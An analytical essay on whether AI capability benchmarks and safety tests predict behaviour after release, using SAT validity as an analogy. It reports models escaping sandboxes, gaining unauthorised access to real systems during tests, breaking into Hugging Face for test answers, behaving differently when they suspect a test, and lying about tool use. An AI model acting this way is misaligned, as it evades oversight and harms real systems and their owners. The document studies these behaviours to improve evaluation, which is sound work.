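Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Mercor's APEX-Agents, all of which give the model what it needs for the task. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But because the tasks are so self-contained, they don't think a high score would mean a model could take over a whole job.

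Their organisation, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to find the relevant context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to people. They say they built their own test partly because developers sometimes train models to a benchmark, which is like teaching a high school student to the SAT.

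This test is probably closer to a real job than GDPval is, but it is narrower, since it covers one small organisation whose employees know a lot about AI. Earning 65% of the marks also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. If the lost marks are for a wrong number in the main chart, someone may have to redo the whole task.

### What people do with the models

Some researchers study records of actual use instead of tests. Wan and colleagues relied partly on such records. They had AI models play the part of workers and estimate how much time a chatbot could save on thousands of tasks, then compared the estimates with Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. Of the tasks with an estimated time saving of at least 25%, 79% had little or no Claude use.

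The estimates were still informative. By the researchers' counts, about 21% of the tasks with large estimated savings had noticeable use, compared with about 5% of the rest. Use also depends on things that have little to do with a model's ability. The simulated workers often couldn't save time because of privacy rules, or because the work took place in a company's own software, which the chatbot couldn't access.

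Records from software companies suggest large and growing effects. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, although others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. Becker and colleagues had warned against this kind of measure because AI can make code longer without making it do more.

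Other researchers try to avoid that problem by estimating how long the work would have taken by hand. METR (2026) had an AI model do this for 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026. The estimates implied that the staff finished these tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. The researcher who did the analysis treats this as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. People tend to give AI the tasks it is good at, including some they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand. Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more than an experienced developer could have done in 24 hours without AI.

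OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, looks at what clients pay for. It finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. The study covers real transactions, but clients' spending depends on many things besides how good the models are.

The company records and the benchmarks both indicate that AI has become much more useful for programming. But the records can't show whether benchmarks rank models correctly, because programmers adopt new models as they come out, while their tools and their skill at using AI also improve. Testing the rankings would require giving comparable work to several models over the same period. A company that already sends its customers' requests to more than one model could do this cheaply by assigning the requests at random and recording which answers people kept.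 If the models came out within a month or two of each other, release date would explain little of the difference in how often people kept their answers, and the company could see how much benchmark scores help predict that difference.

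## Safety tests compared with conduct in use

A company that compares models on its customers' requests gets a result from every request. Safety testers rarely get evidence so easily, because the failures that worry them most may happen once in a million uses, often in conditions that no test reproduced. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Little public data compares safety scores with conduct after release. OpenAI published some in 2026, the closest thing AI has to a validity study. A well-designed test predicted fairly well how often a model would misbehave in ordinary chats, but overall it did no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the previous one.

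### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. For n tasks without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures in ten million similar uses. The true number might be zero, but 1,000 trials can't show that. With 100,000 trials, the limit falls to 0.003%, which still allows 300 failures in ten million uses. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same limit for a sample of that size. To show that a model fails less than once in ten million uses, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

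#### Trials that are not independent

Testers often run one scenario many times, and a model that handles it well once will probably do so again. Suppose the 1,000 trials were 50 runs of each of 20 scenarios. If the scenario completely determined the outcome, there would in effect be only 20 trials, and the limit would be about 14%. More realistically, outcomes within a scenario might have a correlation of 0.2. The standard adjustment then divides 1,000 by 1 + 49 × 0.2, which leaves about 93 effective trials and a limit of roughly 3%, ten times the original figure.

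Failures also come in clusters. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In four of the seven test runs involved, the same model was doing the same task and attacked the same target. One outside partner had built all the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

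#### Conditions that nobody tested

The 3/n rule also applies only to uses like the ones tested. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. (The rate is probably inflated, because an AI auditor was actively trying to provoke the model.)

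A model can therefore behave well in almost every situation but badly most of the time in one unusual situation. If one use in 100,000 involved that situation and the model failed 80% of the time, it would fail 80 times in ten million uses. A test of 1,000 representative uses would have a 99% chance of missing the problem.

### Coaching a model for the test

A developer that knows what a safety test contains can train its model on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried this at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Their test put models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

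The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this training lowered the rate to about 1%.

Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, produced the same improvement. These conversations were quite unlike the test, where the model had to act by itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had not reduced misconduct on separate audits.

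Anthropic's released models show the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which had not, had a misbehavior rate of 0% on the whole test. In situations unlike Sonnet's training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, although their test results suggested they were about equally safe.

Exam coaching can have the same effect. A tutor who teaches algebra may raise a student's maths score and later grades, while one who drills the student on past papers may raise only the score. An admissions office sees the same score in both cases. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train a model directly on a safety test because this makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A buyer might reasonably ask a developer whether it trained its model on anything resembling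 the tests whose results it advertises.

The audits are also tests, and the same company ran them, so the study shows that good training carried over to other tests, but not that it carries over to public use. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized models. The result can still help someone reading safety scores, because if coaching on the test doesn't carry over even to another test, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to real use.

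### Whether safety scores measure safety

Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. On many of the benchmarks, models' safety scores correlated highly with a summary of their capability scores. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Similarly, Desai and colleagues later found that accuracy on the bias test BBQ tracks reasoning.

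Newer work suggests that safety scores may share a general factor of their own. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and asked an AI judge to flag any misconduct. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, a rank correlation of 0.97.

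This is surprising, because most of the WildChat conversations are short and mundane. In 3% of the sample, the user had only said hello. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. Everyday chats may reveal a broad tendency that extends to serious misconduct, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgment about what to refuse.

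As with capability benchmarks, release date could explain much of the agreement, because both sets of scores improved over time. A better check would compare models released in the same period or adjust for the trend over time.

Agreement can disappear in a narrower group of models. After its incidents, Anthropic built two tests of whether a model oversteps its limits when it can't otherwise complete a task. One was the hacking exercise described above. The other gave models coding tasks they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

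| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Mythos 5 does badly on both tests, but Mythos 5.1 had the third-highest rate of severe harm in the hacking exercise even though it never tried to leave the sandbox. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, and Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order, which depends on how the AI auditor works. But anyone who saw only the sandbox results would have badly misjudged how Mythos 5.1 would do in the hacking exercise.

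### Models that recognise a test

It doesn't matter that students know when they are taking the SAT, because the test is meant to show their best work. But a safety test is supposed to show how a model behaves when it isn't trying to pass.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether the model's work came from a test or a real ChatGPT conversation. The copies correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the work from each kind of test, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The copies relied mostly on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py".

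GPT-5.2 raised the possibility that it was being tested much less often unprompted than when asked. Its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a safety test 27% of the time in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own), 1.2% of the time in tests for cheating on tasks, and 0.018% of the time in real conversations. These figures may understate how often it suspected a test, because a model could do so without writing it down.

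If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test scores will understate its misconduct in use. Upstox, a financial news site, reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic didn't think the effect had hidden important problems, partly because it had also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot use.

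The hacking exercise showed the opposite effect. Anthropic found that whenever a model did severe harm, it had treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 took the whole environment for a simulation in 76% of these runs. In the rest, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

Models can't reliably tell a simulation from the real world. If they could, a test like this would overstate the danger. In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 was on the real internet but kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic suspects that models may lean towards believing they are in a simulation because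 so much of their training takes place in simulations.

Testers therefore can't correct a safety score by assuming that models always behave better when they recognise a test. The size and direction of the error seem to depend on the kind of test.

### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

Researchers have tried to account for rare failures by measuring more than whether a model passes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, even if the chance was tiny. They found that the highest chance in a sample of questions rises predictably as the sample grows.

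Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in ten million chance of producing a harmful answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in a million chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of ten million questions will have a 1% chance. A tester who had generated one answer to each of the 10,000 questions would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast works only if people keep asking the kinds of questions that were sampled.

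#### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Williams and colleagues instead took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. An AI grader counted several kinds of misconduct in the new replies to forecast conduct after release. Once the new model was released, the same grader examined its real conversations, so the researchers could compare the model's conduct with the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

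GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did genuine ones (5.1% compared with 5.4%).

The main trial covered 20 kinds of misconduct by GPT-5.4. The researchers finalized their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misconduct | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
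|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassing content | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent and correctly predicted a threefold increase. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

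Across three releases, forecast and actual rates of misconduct had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misconduct are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 made up facts almost 90 times as often as it produced harmful content about self-harm, and anyone who knew the previous model's record could have predicted a large gap.

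The study's figures for GPT-5.4 suggest that the simulation has little incremental validity over the previous model's rates. On the same logarithmic scale, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, and the previous model's rates have a correlation of 0.87. Adding the forecasts to the previous model's rates raises R² from about 76% to about 80%, though this is a rough estimate because there are only 20 categories. The simulation also showed little advantage in the researchers' planned comparison. It was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average.

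#### When behaviour changes

The researchers point out that the simulation did better where behaviour had changed. It predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because it covers only cases where assuming no change was bound to be wrong. Still, those are the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

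The simulation also did better than one of OpenAI's traditional tests, which uses real prompts that had provoked misconduct before. Of the 13 large changes that both methods could address, the simulation predicted the right direction for 12 and the traditional test for 7. Three of the traditional test's six misses concerned extremist content. No model had produced any on that test, so it predicted no change each time, although the actual rates had changed at least 2.5-fold.

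Rates of misconduct also change after a model's release. For a typical kind of misconduct, the rate varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next, though OpenAI's updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. The researchers therefore suspect that forecasts based on the most recent conversations would be more accurate.

The same AI model graded both the forecast and the outcome, so any misconduct it can't detect is missing from both, and their agreement doesn't prove that the grader was right. The main results cover only ordinary ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data, leaving out business customers and the coding tool Codex, where a model can do more damage. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

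#### Forecasts by outsiders

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether the public chats in WildChat could replace them. For each kind of misconduct, they ranked five OpenAI models by their rates on WildChat and again by their rates in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. Comparing models within each kind of misconduct is more informative than pooling all kinds, because some kinds are always more common and that alone would raise a pooled correlation. The result suggests that public chats help predict which model will behave worse, though the correlation for any one kind of misconduct is very uncertain because it is based on only five models.

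The method's errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misconduct most closely tied to agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks) as for the rest. Williams and colleagues have built a more realistic simulation for coding agents, using copies of the code and records of what the tools had returned. An AI judge could no longer tell its output from real work. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks this way, the rates of misconduct were similar to the real ones. That is a good check on the simulation, but forecasting what a new model will do is harder.

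### Incidents and missing denominators

The best-known incidents of 2026 involved agents and happened during testing or inside AI companies. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) describes July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Willison (2026), an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for the solutions to the test it was taking.

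Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company cut off web access for all its internal tests.

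We can't infer much from any of this about how often customers encounter misconduct. In the cybersecurity incidents, the testers had asked the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that released models have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

But the incidents show that safety tests can miss serious problems. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

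Checking a safety score against the number of incidents requires a denominator, and the incident rate varies widely depending on which of the available denominators is used.

| What was searched | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's widest search, 481 million transcripts | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's first search, 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5, 43 runs | 9 | 1 in 5 |

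The last row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and covers a separate set of tests, in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. It includes any action beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people or organisations, while the other rows include only unauthorised access to real systems.

In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone, so the rate of one in 69 million is weak evidence of how it behaves when it has one. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which the model could reach the internet and had some reason to misuse it. Anthropic's assessment doesn't give that number.

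The number of known incidents depends on how hard a company looks. Willison says that Anthropic checked its records because of OpenAI's disclosure. Its first search missed some runs that had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds can easily look worse than one that does neither.

Even an accurate count of incidents can mislead if it ignores how much each model is used. If one model causes 12 incidents in a million uses and another causes 3 in 100,000, the second has fewer incidents but 2.5 times the rate. To validate a safety score, researchers would need such rates for several models doing similar work under similar safeguards.

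### Models that never reach the public

Researchers can compare a model's safety score with its conduct in use only if the developer releases the model. A developer might test 20 versions and release the ten that pass. Those ten might each misbehave about five times in 100,000 conversations, whatever their exact scores, while the ten that failed would each have misbehaved about 50 times. Among the released models, the score would appear not to predict misbehavior, even though the test screened out models that would have misbehaved ten times as often.

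Safeguards can hide a safety test's value, because many tests examine the model alone, while conduct in public use depends on both the model and its safeguards. If a developer responds to a poor score by adding filters, the model with the worst score may cause the fewest incidents, just as extra help for students with low test scores can weaken the link between scores and graduation. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth.

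Developers also consider more than safety when they choose what to release. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The other version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now believes that leaving out the practice was a mistake.

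Nobody can know how the other version would have behaved in use. Anthropic later finished training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with more of this practice. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10 for how badly a model twists evidence to justify its actions, and the released version averaged about 4.1. This supports Anthropic's view that it made a mistake, but the evidence again comes from a test rather than from use.

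A developer could run a simulated deployment on the model versions it rejects and publish the forecasts, but it would have no real conversations to check them against. A limited release of these versions, with close monitoring, would provide those conversations, much as colleges could learn more about the SAT by admitting a few applicants they would normally turn down. But such a release would be hard to justify for a model that had failed a test of dangerous conduct.

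## Does the argument about students carry over to AI models?

Written out in full, the inference from college admissions to AI looks like this:

1. Test scores add little to what colleges already know from students' earlier records.
2. Benchmarks are to AI models what the SAT is to students.
3. Therefore, benchmark scores add little to what a model's earlier record already shows about its deployed behaviour.

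Premise 1 holds at some colleges but not others. Adding test scores to high school GPA raised R² by 14 percentage points at the colleges that Friedman and colleagues studied, but barely improved forecasts in a large urban system.

The answer can also change over time. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) found that each extra 100 SAT points went with a smaller rise in course grades than before. The change was no larger in the courses where students could most easily get AI to do their assignments, which suggests that weaker students' use of AI doesn't explain it. The university also stopped requiring scores for students entering from 2021, which changed whose scores the researchers had. Later entrants without scores had an average first-term GPA of 3.53, compared with 3.68 for those with scores.

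Premise 2 is the bigger problem. The SAT predicts college grades because of facts about teenagers, high schools and colleges, which researchers established by following students. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues more generally that developers validate human tests on a defined human population, and that the tests may not be valid outside it.

This has already happened with one set of tests. For *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), researchers gave language models human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. According to Reynolds's *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026), the models' scores on different questionnaires correlated much as psychologists would expect (0.47 between sexism and racism, for example), but their rankings by score didn't match their rankings by behaviour in related tasks. For sexism and racism,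 models that ranked higher on the questionnaire tended to rank lower on behaviour.

The SAT's success at predicting college grades doesn't justify trusting benchmarks either. That argument assumes benchmarks are like the SAT, so it fails on the same premise 2. Trust in the SAT was justified by checking scores against later grades, and benchmarks rarely get a similar check. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), which analyses 28 documented uses of AI in education, healthcare and software engineering, concludes that people rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent. Documented cases may not be typical, but the audit of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

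### How models differ from students

Friedman and colleagues studied 14,620 separate students, all of whom finished the year with a GPA. Zhu studied 96 model configurations with complete scores, and some of these were the same model with different settings.

Models with different names are often closely related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer more often if they share a developer or architecture or are similar in size. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models, which are the ones people most want to compare, also agreed more often when both were wrong.

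Models from rival developers aren't fully separate cases either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other research and some outcomes surprise everybody.

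Students cram for the SAT, but developers can prepare a model for a benchmark in a way no student can, by testing it repeatedly and adjusting the model itself between attempts.

The student who takes the SAT is the same person who later attends college, but the AI product people use can differ from the tested model. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini ask the chatbots benchmark questions from their own accounts. The answers differed meaningfully from the same models' answers in a blank session, since these products can draw on a user's earlier chats or searches. Developers also keep updating models and their instructions after release.

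Finally, models have no equivalent of first-year GPA, because customers use them for different work, such as writing code or replying politely to a complaint. The work can also depend on the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives every model the same prompts, but in real use the prompts come out of the interaction between the model and its users. If people bring harder problems to a model that handles easy ones well, a better model might fail as often as a worse one. Colleges have a milder version of this problem, because strong students often choose harder courses.

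### A new model has no grades

These differences make benchmarks harder to validate, but not less useful than the SAT. Benchmarks might be more useful, because there is less other evidence about a new model than about a college applicant. A college that ignores the SAT still has four years of an applicant's grades. Someone evaluating a new model has only the behavior of earlier models and whatever the developer observed before release, much of which outsiders never see.

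A model's predecessor is sometimes a good guide to its behaviour. In the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues, the previous model's rates of misconduct predicted the next model's about as well as an elaborate simulation did. But a predecessor's record can't reveal new kinds of misconduct, such as "calculator hacking", which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. This is only one case, discovered in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

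So even if the SAT added nothing to a high school transcript, a benchmark could add a lot to a model's much shorter record. Benchmarks probably add the most for a new developer's first model, or for a model with new abilities such as controlling a computer. They should add less after release, because a company that has used a model for a month has some evidence of how well it works.

### When one result leads to another

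Reynolds's paper is about how people get from a benchmark score to a claim about practical use. They usually reason in steps. For example, a model does well on legal questions, so a product built on it will draft good memos, so lawyers who check the drafts will produce reliable work. Reynolds argues that there can be no evidence for the whole chain even when there is good evidence for each step.

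Reynolds checks a chain of studies by describing what each study tested, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome and over what period. Two studies connect only if the first ends where the second begins on all five counts, or if someone has shown that the difference doesn't matter.

In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in an AI product's drafts. Both results are correct, but the product fails to find a crucial case for 20% of requests, so a fifth of the final memos are defective. Neither result reveals this problem, because the benchmark included the relevant texts and so didn't cover the search, and the lawyers were looking for fake citations, not missing ones.

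Something similar has happened with real products. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases. Reynolds cites a study that found hallucinations in more than 17% of answers from two of these tools.

A prediction made by chaining studies together can be wrong even when the studies match perfectly. Suppose a high-scoring model makes a serious error in 10 of 100 drafts and a low-scoring one in 30 of 100, and reviewers catch 36 of the 40 errors, or 90%. Applying that rate to both models predicts that one error will remain in the high scorer's memos and three in the low scorer's. But if the high scorer's errors are subtler, reviewers might catch only 7 of its 10 and 29 of the low scorer's 30. Three errors would then remain in the high scorer's memos and one in the low scorer's, the reverse of the prediction.

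If applied too strictly, Reynolds's test would rule out almost every forecast, because next month's work always differs somewhat from last month's. SAT questions hardly resemble a history seminar, yet scores predict college GPA. Such a mismatch is acceptable, as Reynolds agrees, once somebody has measured how well scores predict the later work. Researchers have done this many times for the SAT, but they haven't done it for most benchmarks.

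A buyer can also skip the benchmark and test the product directly. In Reynolds's main example, also invented, a law firm tries one AI product on 200 requests of each of two types. A lawyer reviews the resulting memos and finds serious defects in 1 of the 200 about termination clauses and 18 of the 200 about notice periods. The firm can now approve the product for termination clauses but not for notice periods. Because it tested only one product, with one score, it can't tell whether the benchmark predicts defects, but it no longer needs to know that to make this decision.

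### Two choices

Gaebler and colleagues found that a much better forecast can lead to only slightly better decisions. How far this applies to AI depends on the decision being made.

#### Buying one of three similar models

Suppose a company is choosing among three new models that would each handle about 80% of its requests, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between models. The best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so if the company knew which model was best, it would gain 1.7 points over choosing at random. If benchmark scores correlate at 0.3 with success among models this similar, picking the top scorer gains 0.5 points.

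Price or speed could easily matter more than a model's benchmark score. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that the model with the best score is not necessarily the best choice once you also consider memory, response time and how well the model follows the required format.

The company could instead try each model on 200 of its own requests. The margin of error on the difference between two models would be about 8 points, so the trial couldn't separate these three. It would still reveal a model that was bad at this company's particular work, and choosing such a model is the mistake most worth avoiding. If the three are within a few points of each other, a wrong choice matters little unless the company handles an enormous number of requests, since a half-point difference affects 5,000 requests in a million.

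#### Releasing a model

Now suppose 2% of a developer's finished models have a serious hidden flaw, and releasing a flawed model does 40 times as much harm as delaying a model long enough to find and fix the flaw. With no test, the developer does best to release everything. The average harm per model is then 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 times the harm of one delay.

A safety test catches 70% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If the developer delays every model the test flags, it delays 6.3% of all models and releases the 0.6% that are flawed but were missed by the test. If releasing a flawed model is as bad as 40 delays, the average loss per model is 0.063 + 0.006 × 40, or about 0.30 delays.

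The test cuts the expected loss by more than 60%, even though it changes only about 6% of decisions and accounts for only 14% of the variation in whether a model is flawed. In the GRE study, by contrast, the changed decisions mostly replaced one applicant with a similar one.

The benefit depends almost entirely on the test catching 70% of flawed models. If the developer has trained its models on similar tests and the test now catches only 10%, the average loss is 0.77 delays, hardly better than with no test. Nobody knows the true figure for any real safety test, because measuring it requires many models with known flaws. A developer could plant flaws in some models and see how many the test finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

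### The study that would answer the question

A company that sends coding requests to many models could measure a capability benchmark's incremental validity directly.

A study of whether benchmark scores predict performance would first define the outcome, for example the share of a model's code changes that maintainers merge and keep for at least 30 days. The maintainers shouldn't know which model wrote the code, and at least two of them should judge some of the same changes to show how much the outcome depends on who is judging. Researchers often skip this check. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance.

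Next, the company would randomly assign each person to a model. This is better than assigning each request separately, because users can then adapt to their model as they normally would.

A study would record two forecasts for each model before seeing any outcomes. One would use only the model's release date, its developer, and how often maintainers had merged the previous model's code. The other would add the benchmark score.

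Researchers have already done parts of this. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and froze their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and used the previous model's record as a baseline. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a similar system for product changes in AI assistants. The system freezes its scores and the rule for turning them into forecasts before any user in the comparison sees the change, then stores each forecast with the result of the live experiment. The experiments measure how much people engage with the assistant, which isn't the same as how much it helps them, since an assistant could raise engagement by taking longer to answer a question.

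Williams and colleagues studied one series of models from one developer. A broader study should fit its forecasts on some developers' models and check them on another's. Otherwise, a forecast could succeed just because the models used to check it come from the same families as those used to fit it.

The study also needs outcomes for models with poor scores, or selection will hide much of the benchmark's ability to predict outcomes. For coding, the company could give a small share of its low-stakes requests to weak models and would lose only some time. For safety benchmarks, this is reasonable only where the misconduct is mild, such as making up facts, and someone checks the answers before anybody relies on them.

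### How many models it would take

Suppose the study finds a correlation of 0.50 between benchmark scores and outcomes. The table shows how precise that estimate would be for different numbers of independent cases.

| Independent cases | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.32 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 14,620 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

A sample of 20 models can't show whether the benchmark is nearly useless or better than almost any admissions test, but a sample as large as Friedman and colleagues' sample of students would leave little doubt about how useful it is.

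Twenty real models are unlikely to be independent. Suppose five developers each made four of them, and models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.7 on both the benchmark and the outcome. The 20 models then provide roughly as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval includes zero.

Existing studies have this problem too. Wan and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval, but they used only ten models. For any one occupation, a correlation of that size has a confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over occupations reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem, because the same ten models appear in all of them.

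Incremental validity is even harder to measure. If the earlier record accounts for half of the variation in outcomes and the benchmark adds 5 percentage points, a study would need nearly 80 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

#### What task-level data can add

Benchmark designers usually publish only a total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should also publish each model's answer to each task. Its authors have collected more than 10.7 million such answers to over 160,000 tasks.

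Answers like these can reveal questions that are faulty or that every model now gets right. They also show differences that don't appear in a total score. Reynolds describes an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Scores on individual questions moved by nearly 7 percentage points on average, but gains and losses cancelled out, so the typical total score moved by less than 1 point. A buyer with task-level data could look at just the tasks that resemble its own work.

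But the 10.7 million answers come from only 444 models. In a study of how well scores predict deployed behaviour, each model is one data point, however many questions it answers. Reynolds warns that repeating one system's score across hundreds of requests "manufactures a sample size".

Task-level data also makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. If none of the 160,000 tasks had any relation to the outcome, about 8,000 would still pass the usual test of statistical significance. A new benchmark built from those 8,000 would fit the 20 models in the study very well but would not predict the outcome for the next model. To avoid this, a researcher has to choose the tasks first and then check them on models released later.

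#### What repeated releases can add

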